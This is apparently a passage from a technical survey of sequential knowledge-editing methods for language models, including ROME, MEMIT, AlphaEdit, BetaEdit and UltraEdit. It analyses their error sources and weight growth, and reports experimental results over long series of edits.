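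Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that cause in ROME's published code. The formula contains the subject's key in several places, and it should be the same key each time, averaged over random prefixes. The code used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

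The denominator is always positive when both of its keys are the same, but it can be close to zero when they differ, and dividing by it then produces a very large change.

In the two-component memory, for example, the covariance $C$ has 4 and 1 on the diagonal, and the edit should make the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$. ROME's correct denominator is 1.25. If the bare prompt instead gives the key $(1,-0.2)$, the denominator drops to $0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$, and the second row of the change becomes $(16, 64)$ instead of $(0.4, 1.6)$. The edit still succeeds, because the matrix returns exactly $(1,3)$ for the bare prompt's key, but it ruins the layer by shifting the output for the old key $(0,1)$ by 64.

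Gupta and colleagues repaired the code in two ways. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, and p-ROME uses the bare key throughout. The table shows results for GPT-J after 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

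The r-ROME repair removed the sudden failures but not the gradual damage. Specificity was 80.6% when each edit started from the original model and 59.5% after 5,000 edits in sequence. Performance on language tasks still declined over long series of edits, which Gupta and colleagues regard as an inherent limitation of ROME.

The error also affects how to read earlier comparisons. The MEMIT paper came out before it was fixed, so edits that disable the model may account for much of ROME's failure in that paper after 10,000 sequential edits.

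*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested C-ROME, which also uses the averaged key throughout. The models stayed stable, but they mostly failed to learn the facts that had caused collapse. For those facts, the bare key is very different from the averaged one, so a test prompt without a prefix doesn't retrieve the new value. Adding one of the random prefixes before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization remained low, at 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J.

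### Larger weights and lost abilities

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked performance on general tasks as edits accumulated in more models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2. They tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND and the editing of knowledge neurons. Later researchers cite their work and that of Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli for the finding that ROME and MEMIT can destroy general abilities within a few hundred sequential edits.

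Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, examined the size of the weights as a possible cause. They wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, 100 at a time, and measured the Frobenius norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). MEMIT increased the norm to more than 10 times its original value. AlphaEdit, a later method that projects each update away from directions used by existing knowledge, roughly doubled it.

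Larger matrices produce larger outputs, and a transformer's final hidden state is the sum of all its layers' outputs. Gupta and colleagues ran 30,000 Wikipedia examples through the models and compared the length of the vector that each attention and MLP module adds to this sum. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total length. Its share was 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85%.

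The edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network, an effect called "importance hacking". The other layers still do their part in tasks such as judging a film review, but they now contribute little compared with the edited layers.

So far, this shows only that the weights grow as the model loses abilities. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a term to MEMIT's objective that penalizes large weight changes. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3's combined CounterFact score was 71.9 with the penalty and 50.1 without it, and the model maintained its performance on six language tasks through many more edits. Since the penalty acts directly on the weights, this is good evidence that their growth causes some of the damage.

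Another cause is that MEMIT's search for target vectors makes the model too certain of new facts. Llama-3 gave edited facts an average probability of 77%, compared with 49% for facts it had learned in training. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one after every prefix, the score rose from 50.1 to 57.2. Early stopping also raised the entropy of generated text to 561, whereas the weight penalty alone left it at 367, about as low as with neither change. Combining the two changes, a method they call ENCORE, gave a score of 73.7 and kept the model's language abilities close to their original level.

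How much the penalty helps depends on the method and the model. It helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than MEMIT. In Llama-2, MEMIT still scored 67.9 after 10,000 edits without the penalty, and adding it raised the score to only 74.9.

### How a second update undoes part of the first

Repeating MEMIT's calculation for each new fact introduces an error that a penalty on large changes does not correct. The derivation assumes that the current weight matrix is the best fit to the memories represented by $C_0$. After the first edit, the weight matrix is the best fit to those memories and the new fact together, but repeated MEMIT uses the same $C_0$ for the next fact. The matrix it inverts omits the first fact's key, so the calculation does not penalize changes to the first fact's output.

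The small memory shows what this costs. MEMIT's first edit moved the output for $(1,1)$ by 1.11 of the required 2, and the second row of the change was $(0.22, 0.89)$. As a side effect, the old key $(0,1)$ now returns $(0, 1.89)$ instead of $(0,1)$. Suppose the second request is that $(0,1)$ keep its original value. Its residual is then $(0,-0.89)$. If the calculation leaves out the first key, the matrix to invert is

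$$C_0 + k_2k_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second update adds $(0, -0.44)$ to the second row, which becomes $(0.22, 0.44)$. This reduces the total change in the output for $(1,1)$ to 0.67, undoing two fifths of the first edit.

Including the first key gives

$$C_0 + k_1k_1^T + k_2k_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second update is now $(0.06, -0.32)$, the row becomes $(0.29, 0.57)$, and the output for $(1,1)$ has moved by 0.86. This is exactly the solution that MEMIT finds when it receives both requests in one batch:

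$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{14}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 & 0.57 \end{pmatrix}$$

Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the two requests pull the same matrix in opposite directions and even the best joint solution reduces the first edit from 1.11 to 0.86. The remaining drop, from 0.86 to 0.67, comes from leaving out the first key. In a long series, every later edit with an overlapping key can weaken an earlier edit a little more. This fits the gradual forgetting that Gupta and colleagues observed, where a model lost facts about subjects that the later edits never mentioned.

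### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues sort sequential methods by how much they take into account from earlier edits. History-agnostic methods, such as repeated MEMIT, take nothing into account. History-regularized methods, such as AlphaEdit in its usual form, include the keys of past edits in the matrix they invert. The third kind is a rule of their own, which reproduces the batch solution at every step. They derived an upper bound on the norm of the weight matrix $W_t$ after $t$ edits for each:

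$$\begin{aligned}
\text{history-agnostic:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\, t \\
\text{history-regularized:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1 + \log t) \\
\text{batch-equivalent:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

$C_r$ and $C_k$ are the maximum lengths of a residual and a key. The number $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the average squared component of the keys in any direction, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the old keys. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits in the first case, logarithmically in the second, and not at all in the third.

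Liu and colleagues use a memory with a single weight to show that weights can keep growing as edits arrive one after another. Every key is 1, there is one old memory, and every edit brings the same residual, set to 1. A history-agnostic method adds 1/2 to the weight each time, for a total of 50 after 100 edits. A history-regularized method divides by a larger number at each edit, so it adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of 4.2. Solving for all 100 edits at once adds 100/101. However, the example assumes that the residual stays the same size even after the weight has passed its target. A residual measured on the current output would shrink as the weight approached the target.

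The bounds are also less informative about real experiments than they look. MEMIT usually gives the old memories a weight of 15,000. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, each update can then add at most $C_rC_k/(15{,}000\,\alpha)$ to the norm, so 10,000 edits can add at most two thirds of $C_rC_k/\alpha$, which is below even the constant bound. If keys and residuals stayed within fixed limits, the theorem would give no reason to expect repeated MEMIT to collapse within 10,000 edits.

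The residuals and keys probably don't stay within fixed limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow along with the edited weights, and they use this to explain the explosive growth just before a collapse. MEMIT's design allows such a feedback loop because it caps each correction at a fraction of the hidden state's length. Once earlier edits have lengthened the hidden states, later corrections can be larger too.

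In tests by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000 edits. Adding past keys to MEMIT delayed the failure considerably, until around 6,000 edits, when the model's weights grew dramatically and both the success of the edits and the model's language ability declined sharply.

The norm does not always grow steadily. It increased with every update when Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added 100 facts at a time. When Liu and colleagues added one fact at a time, the norm rose over the long term but sometimes fell sharply from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J.

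Another group of methods computes an ordinary update and then filters it. RECT, which Gu, Xu and colleagues proposed, sets the small entries of each update to zero. Liu and colleagues applied RECT and three other filters to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past keys. The filters delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits, and stronger filtering made the edits less successful.

### A sequential rule that gives the batch solution

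The rule proposed by Liu and colleagues keeps the original matrix $W_0$ and the total change so far, $\Delta$. It also keeps a matrix $A$, which contains the old covariance and the keys of all edits so far. Suppose the next fact has the key $k$ and the target $v$. With MEMIT's usual weighting, the rule first adds $kk^T$ to $A$ and then adds this correction to $\Delta$:

$$(v - W_0k - \Delta k)\,k^T A^{-1}$$

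Here $v - W_0k$ is the gap between the target and the original matrix's output. Subtracting $\Delta k$ removes what earlier edits already add to the output for the new key. In the small example, the second request's target is the original output, so its residual relative to $W_0$ is zero. The first edit added 0.89 to that output, so the rule applies a correction of $-0.89$ and reaches the batch solution. Without the subtraction, the second update would be zero, and the output for $(0,1)$ would remain wrong by 0.89.

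Methods like AlphaEdit already keep past keys, so the new rule must differ in some other way. Liu and colleagues write the older update without the subtraction, but this makes a difference only if the residual is measured on the original model. Measured on the edited model, the residual is $v - (W_0 + \Delta)k$, which already includes the subtraction, so the older update matches the new rule exactly if the keys and targets are the same. This is why adding the first key was enough in the small example.

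The remaining difference is where the keys and targets come from. Liu and colleagues compute both on the original weights, even after earlier edits, so each fact contributes the same key-target pair as it would in a batch. A method that searches for its targets on the edited model gets different pairs, and damage from earlier edits can affect them. Liu and colleagues don't say which model supplies the older methods' residuals, but their explanation of the explosive growth makes sense only if it is the edited model.

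The table shows results for the MEMIT version of the rule in Qwen3-8B, with CounterFact edits inserted one at a time. Success and generalization require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, which is a stricter standard than CounterFact's usual one. The last two columns give accuracy on judging sentiment and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Edits | Success | Generalization | Specificity | Sentiment | MMLU |
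|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 |

The model does not collapse, and its language ability barely changes, but it gives the new answer to only about half of the rephrased prompts. The specificity figures are low mainly because the scoring is strict, since even an unedited model seldom gives the expected answer as its top prediction. In Llama-3, methods that left the original weights unchanged reached at most 21.6% specificity. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit reached 20.8% specificity after 10,000 edits, with 92.5% success and 71.4% generalization.

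The weights also keep growing. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the norm of the matrix in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B rose about 25%, from 170 to 212, while the norms in the other four edited layers rose by 4% to 12%. The theorem by Liu and colleagues keeps only an upper limit constant, so the weights can still grow beneath it, although they describe the growth as "time-invariant".

#### Rounding errors and several layers

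The rule gives the same result as batch editing only in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and a calculation that builds on its own previous result carries the rounding errors forward. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of running the rule in Qwen3-8B, using ordinary 32-bit numbers. The percentages show success on CounterFact.

| Calculation | After 2,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
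| One batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Update the inverse and the weights step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Compute a new inverse each time, update the weights step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Compute both afresh from running totals and the original weights | 97.6 | 91.3 |

The first step-by-step version took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits in Llama-3, compared with 16 for sequential MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit, because it never has to invert a large matrix again. However, rounding errors lower its success rate by 10 points. The last version is slower because it has to solve the full system again whenever it updates the model, but it matches the batch result on every measure. In effect, it is batch editing with the list of facts compressed into two running totals. Its match with the batch result is less surprising than the phrase "sequential editing" suggests, because the method avoids building on an already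 edited matrix.

The guarantee also covers only edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent targets. Standard MEMIT doesn't meet this condition because it edits its layers in order, and each edit depends on the layers below. When Liu and colleagues applied their rule to this procedure in Qwen3-8B, the result no longer matched the batch solution. They computed the target vectors on either the original model or the edited one. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, success was 89.7% with original targets and 93.8% with updated ones, compared with 92.1% for batch editing. On zsRE, the figures were 88.8%, 98.3% and 91.3%, in the same order. So the mathematical equivalence requires targets from the original model, but they aren't always the best choice in practice.

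Matching the batch result exactly is a drawback when a fact changes more than once. Suppose one request changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and a later one changes it to golf. Both requests have the same key and stay in the running totals with equal weight, so the least-squares solution fits the average of the two targets. To replace the first answer properly, an editor would have to subtract the old key-target pair from the totals before adding the new one.

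## Projection and normalization as ways to keep long series stable

The batch-equivalent rule avoids collapse by treating a series of edits as one growing batch. Other methods try to make each update less harmful. Some confine the update to directions that preserved knowledge doesn't use, and others rescale the gradients from which they calculate it.

### Confining the change to unused directions

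MEMIT gives up some accuracy on old facts in order to fit new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off. If the columns of $K_0$ are the preserved keys and a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer's outputs for those keys stay exactly the same, however large the change is. Such a change responds only to directions at right angles to every preserved key. Together these directions form the null space of the preserved keys.

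To find them, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. The eigenvalue of a direction $u$ is the sum of $(k \cdot u)^2$ over all preserved keys $k$, so it is zero only if no preserved key has any component along $u$. They collect the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection matrix

$$P = \hat U \hat U^T$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps the part of it that lies in unused directions and deletes the rest. A change of the form $\Delta = BP$ therefore does not change the layer's output for the preserved keys, for any matrix $B$.

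This makes MEMIT's penalty on old facts unnecessary. AlphaEdit looks for the $B$ that minimizes

$$\|(W + BP)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|BP\|^2 + \|BPK_p\|^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the residuals, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^TP + \Delta + \Delta K_pK_p^TP = 0$$

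and therefore

$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

MEMIT's formula with past keys uses $K_0K_0^T$ instead of the identity matrix $I$ and does not include $P$. Since $P$ depends only on the preserved keys, it can be calculated once per layer and reused for all later edits.

Suppose that every preserved key in the two-component memory points along $(1,0)$. $P$ then keeps only the second coordinate. The edit should again make the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and the formula gives

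$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $(1,1)$ moves by 1 instead of the required 2, because the penalty on the size of the change limits it. The output for $(1,0)$ doesn't move. But if the memory also holds a preserved key at $(1, 0.1)$, the output for that key shifts by 0.1, a tenth of the edit's effect on $(1,1)$.

An exact null space would rule this out, since the key $(1, 0.1)$ has a nonzero second coordinate. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. If $K_0$ contains $(1,0)$ 99 times and $(1, 0.1)$ once, the smaller eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ is 0.0099, and its direction is almost exactly the second coordinate, which therefore counts as unused. Ten edits that each push the output in the same direction by 1 would then shift the output for $(1, 0.1)$ by 1 in total, as much as one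 intended edit. Shifts in different directions would partly cancel.

### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into three models in batches of 100. The table compares AlphaEdit with MEMIT.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion), no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
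| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 | 626.6 |
| MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 597.9 |

The improvement is very large in Llama-3. In GPT-J, MEMIT already inserted nearly all the facts, and AlphaEdit mainly reduced the damage to neighbouring subjects and free text.

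Llama-3 still lost 21.6 points of specificity, so the projection did not preserve all existing knowledge: many answers about neighbouring subjects changed. Either the keys for those subjects lie outside the sample that Fang and colleagues used to estimate $K_0$, or the projection protects them only approximately.

Llama-3 performed about as well on six language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as it had before editing, while the other methods brought its scores close to zero by around 2,000 edits. Adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editors improved their editing scores by an average of 28.2% and their scores on general tasks by 42.7%.

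### An independent reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the published code on the same three models in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits, their scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity closely matched the original figures. In Llama-3, for example, the scores were 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%, respectively.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the results for free text. Their fluency scores were 8% to 15% lower than the published ones, and their reference scores, which compare the text with articles about the new object, were about 3 to 10 times lower. Part of the gap comes from the evaluation code, because the unedited models also scored too low. They suspected a function that generates text for several prompts at once. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They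 could not determine whether the editing or a remaining fault in the code caused this.

AlphaEdit also worked in three of the five additional models that Suresh and Hariharan tested. It reached 99.8% efficacy in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only 48.9% in Phi-3 and 45.3% in Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, a normalization step rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the hidden state, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that a change in the output reaches the hidden state unaltered. Before any editing, Phi-3 already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 46.4% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the three original models. This is close to chance, so the failure in Phi-3 is weak evidence about the projection.

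Suresh and Hariharan then extended the series to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models, which is about chance. At 10,000, it was still near 48% in GPT-2 XL and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, but had risen to 69.4% in Llama-3 and 97.8% in GPT-J. They suggest that the edits may use up the available null space at around 5,000, though they say GPT-J's recovery could be an artifact of the evaluation.

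Other experiments make it doubtful that models share a limit of 5,000 edits. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) used AlphaEdit to insert 5,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and the new answer was still the model's top prediction in 95.9% of cases. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026), a study of how to merge edits from several institutions, reports 97.1% success for 5,000 edits made to GPT-2 XL in one place. The evidence of damage to Llama-3 is more consistent. Liu, Liu and Li found that AlphaEdit's efficacy on that model had fallen to zero by 5,000 single edits. In the reproduction, Llama-3's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

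### How much leaks through the projection

Liu, Liu and Li measured directly how far the projection fails to protect old outputs. They define knowledge leakage as

$$\|(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of all updates so far and $V_0 = WK_0$ holds the original outputs. With an exact null space, the leakage would be zero after any number of edits. Over 2,000 single edits in Llama-3, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero from the start, grew steadily, and often exceeded MEMIT's. This was true both with and without the term that protects earlier edits.

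AlphaEdit can do worse than MEMIT because it treats changes in all directions with eigenvalues below a cut-off as harmless, whereas MEMIT still penalizes them. AlphaEdit needs the cut-off because $K_0K_0^T$ usually has no zero eigenvalues. Its true null space then contains only the zero vector, so an exact projection would prevent every edit.

Liu, Liu and Li's BetaEdit restores this penalty. It keeps the projection but adds the old keys, weighted by $\lambda_1$, to the matrix it inverts. In the small memory with 100 preserved keys, a weight of 100 reduces the edit's movement from 1 to 0.67 and the unwanted shift at $(1, 0.1)$ from 0.1 to 0.067. This brings back the compromise between old and new facts that AlphaEdit was meant to remove, but only within the directions the projection allows.

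The second repair updates the projection itself. Let $C^{(t)}$ be the weighted sum of the old keys' products and those of all edits before step $t$:

$$C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^T + \sum_{i<t} K_iK_i^T$$

BetaEdit computes a new projection $P_t$ from this matrix, using only eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02, and the update becomes

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^TP_t\left(\lambda_2I + (K_tK_t^T + C^{(t)})P_t\right)^{-1}$$

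The number $\lambda_2$, which Liu, Liu and Li set to 10, keeps the calculation stable. They refresh the projection only once every 1,000 edits because finding the eigenvectors is slow. Adding keys can only raise the eigenvalues, so a refresh can never increase the number of directions available to later edits.

The table gives results for 10,000 CounterFact facts inserted one at a time. An answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction.

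| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion), AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 78.5 | 54.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 82.6 | 40.3 | 3.9 |
| BetaEdit | 86.0 | 41.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3 (8 billion), AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 73.2 | 57.4 | 10.2 |

Preventing the collapse is an improvement, and Llama-3 still scored 57.4 on MMLU. But specificity fell from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3 and from 21.8% to 10.2% in Llama-3, so the edited models had lost more than half of the answers about neighbouring subjects that they used to get right. Strict scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the low specificity.

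In Qwen3 and Llama-3, removing either repair reduced efficacy on CounterFact to zero by 5,000 edits. GPT-J still reached about 96% at that point with either repair removed, another sign that it tolerates editing unusually well. When Liu, Liu and Li applied the refreshed projection to MEMIT and two other editors, those also still worked after 10,000 edits. So although the original projection leaks, keeping new edits away from directions used by earlier ones seems to help other methods too.

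Including past keys also provably reduces the total change in the weights, as long as no two updates point in opposing directions. In a test of whether the content of the past keys matters, replacing them with the keys of randomly chosen subjects slowed the growth of the weights but made the edits less successful. Doubling the weight that MEMIT gives to old memories had the same effects.

The method depends on editing at the last subject token. When Liu, Liu and Li edited Llama-3 at the last token of the prompt instead, efficacy was only 54.7% after 300 edits, even with past keys included, and the model was useless by 2,000 edits. Many prompts end in a common word such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. Keys also overlap when several edits concern the same subject.

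### From learned editors to normalized gradients

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit needs many steps of gradient descent for each fact. Editors in the tradition of MEND use a single gradient. If an MLP's second matrix receives the vector $h$ at some token and returns $u = Wh$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix is

$$\nabla_W = v h^T$$

where $v$ is the gradient with respect to the output $u$. Two vectors therefore contain all the information in a gradient with millions of entries. MEND's hypernetwork predicts its update from these two vectors.

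Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, note that MEND and its successors MALMEN and RLEdit also share a step they call lifelong normalization. These methods subtract a running mean from the gradients and divide the result by a running standard deviation before using them. MALMEN and RLEdit then combine the hypernetwork's results for a batch by ridge regression, a least-squares calculation with a penalty on the size of the change.

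A hypernetwork learns from the model as it was during training, but every edit changes the model, so the hypernetwork's predictions gradually become less suitable. RLEdit reduces this mismatch. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed the hypernetwork and kept the normalization and the regression.

For each new fact, UltraEdit records $h$ and $v$ at the position where the model should produce the answer, so it doesn't need to find the subject's name. It joins them into one vector $z$ and normalizes each component separately:

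$$\tilde z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ cover all the edits so far. If $N$ edits have already contributed and a new batch of $n$ has the mean $\bar z$, the running mean changes by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar z - \mu)$$

and a similar formula updates $\sigma$. The method needs only these totals and no list of earlier facts.

Suppose that past gradients have a mean of $(5, 0)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and that two new edits have the gradients $(6, 0.01)$ and $(6, -0.01)$. Before normalization, these point in almost the same direction, so either edit would also move the model towards the other. After normalization, they become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal. Subtracting the mean removes what most edits have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small component that distinguishes these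 two.

UltraEdit splits $\tilde z$ back into $\tilde h$ and $\tilde v$ and sets the desired change in the layer's output to

$$t = -\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde v$$

The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards a higher loss, and $\eta$ is a step size. With the original vectors $h$ as the columns of $H$ and the desired changes as the columns of $T$, the update is

$$\Delta = TH^T(HH^T + I)^{-1}$$

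This is the MEMIT formula with the identity matrix in place of the covariance of old keys, and rescaled gradients in place of residuals. For a single edit, the output moves by $t$ times $\|h\|^2/(1+\|h\|^2)$. Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit in Llama-3, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit. However, the method does not check whether the new answer has become the most likely one.

Gu and colleagues argue that normalization makes the old covariance approximately equal to the identity matrix, and that UltraEdit therefore protects old knowledge much as MEMIT does. But their formula uses the original $h$, not the normalized one. Scaling each component separately also leaves correlations between components in place, and the statistics come from edits, whereas MEMIT's covariance comes from ordinary text. Because of these gaps, the support for UltraEdit is mainly experimental.

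### Two million edits

To test very long series, Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench, a set of over 2 million facts from Wikidata with questions written by GPT-4o-mini. After 2 million edits in batches of 100, Llama-3 scored 83.5% on the edited questions, 79.1% on rephrased ones and 78.1% on unrelated ones. GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, scored almost as well. In shorter tests, the method also worked in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

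A high specificity score does not by itself show that the edits left unrelated knowledge intact. According to Ma and colleagues, unedited Llama-3 answers only 27.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. Its score rose to 68.7% after 20,000 UltraEdit edits and to 78.1% after 2 million. If the edits had not affected how the model answers unrelated questions, the score would have stayed near 27%. The edits may have taught the model what answers in this data set usually look like, which would raise the score even if unrelated knowledge was not preserved.

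Gu and colleagues' main claim covers 2 million edits, but they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the edited models' general performance after that many. They did test Llama-3 after 20,000 zsRE edits, one hundredth as many, and found almost no change on sentiment, paraphrase, inference and MMLU. A high score on edited questions doesn't show that general performance held up, since a model may keep giving inserted answers after its other abilities have declined.

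### What happens without normalization

When both groups tested UltraEdit-style editors without normalization, the edits seem to have stopped working, though Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse and Gu and colleagues as a drastic drop. Averaged over three models on zsRE, UltraEdit's efficacy fell from 84.5% to 36.2% and its generalization from 80.2% to 35.3%. Before any editing, the same models averaged 36.1% and 35.3%, based on figures from Ma and colleagues. On another set of facts in Mistral, Ma and colleagues' own editor scored 39.13% without normalization, and the unedited model scored 39.14%.

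Ma and colleagues confirm that the updates became very small without normalization. Normalization therefore gives gradients a usable size, but this experiment alone can't separate that benefit from any protection against interference. Gu and colleagues did destroy the models in a different test, where they kept normalization but stopped updating its statistics. Efficacy fell to 1.1% and specificity to 0.1%, so outdated statistics are evidently much worse than no normalization.

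The table gives efficacy after 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100, as measured by Ma and colleagues.

| Method | Mistral (7 billion) | Llama-3 (8 billion) | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.5 | 36.8 | 27.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 86.1 | 50.2 |
| MEND | 3.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| MALMEN | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 71.6 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| UltraEdit | 85.3 | 90.1 | 78.0 |
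| StableEdit | 87.4 | 90.6 | 82.1 |

MEND and MALMEN also use normalization but failed in all three models, so normalization alone is not enough. A likely reason for the failures is that the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model changes. AlphaEdit's results range from total failure to 86.1%, so a maximum number of edits for the method would mean little without the model, the facts and the batch size.

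### Why early edits can help later ones

Ma and colleagues also divided a series of edits in half. In one run they made all the edits, and in another they made only the second half. The later edits worked better in the full run, even though earlier edits might be expected to leave less room for them.

Their explanation is that early edits improve the running statistics. They split each gradient into a part $\mu$ that all edits share on average and a part $\zeta$ specific to one edit:

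$$v = \mu + \zeta$$

If $m$ is the estimated mean and $\hat\Sigma$ the estimated covariance, normalization gives

$$\tilde v = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\zeta + \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu - m)$$

The second term is the error in the mean, which pushes all edits in the same direction. As $m$ gets closer to $\mu$, this term shrinks, leaving mainly the specific part. The specific parts of unrelated edits have little in common, so the updates become nearly orthogonal. In GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalization and moved far from zero without it.

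The weights grow much more slowly when updates are orthogonal. With batches of 100, 2 million edits make 20,000 updates. For updates of equal length, the sum would be 20,000 times as long as one update if they all pointed the same way, but about 141 times as long (the square root of 20,000) if they were all orthogonal. The total still grows, and the theorem limits only the expected size of each update.

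The proof needs several assumptions:

- The edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Gradients change smoothly as the weights change, and their variance is limited in every direction but never zero.
- Certain quantities in the regression and the inverse covariance have finite fourth moments, which rules out extreme values that are too frequent.
- The mean and covariance of the gradients change less and less from step to step, fast enough that their total drift over an endless series is finite.

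Real updates can violate the first assumption, because an election or a company merger changes many related facts at once. The last assumption is the most demanding, since it requires the model's gradients to stabilize during editing, which is close to what the theory is supposed to explain. Ma and colleagues show that small updates cause little drift, and describe a feedback loop in which stable updates and accurate statistics sustain each other. But they prove only that the updates stay bounded, and bounded updates could still cause the same amount of drift at every step.

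They couldn't observe the true mean and covariance, so they checked this assumption on the running estimates, which changed less and less. This is weak support because each new batch counts for less in a running average, so the average changes more slowly even if the true mean keeps moving at a constant rate.

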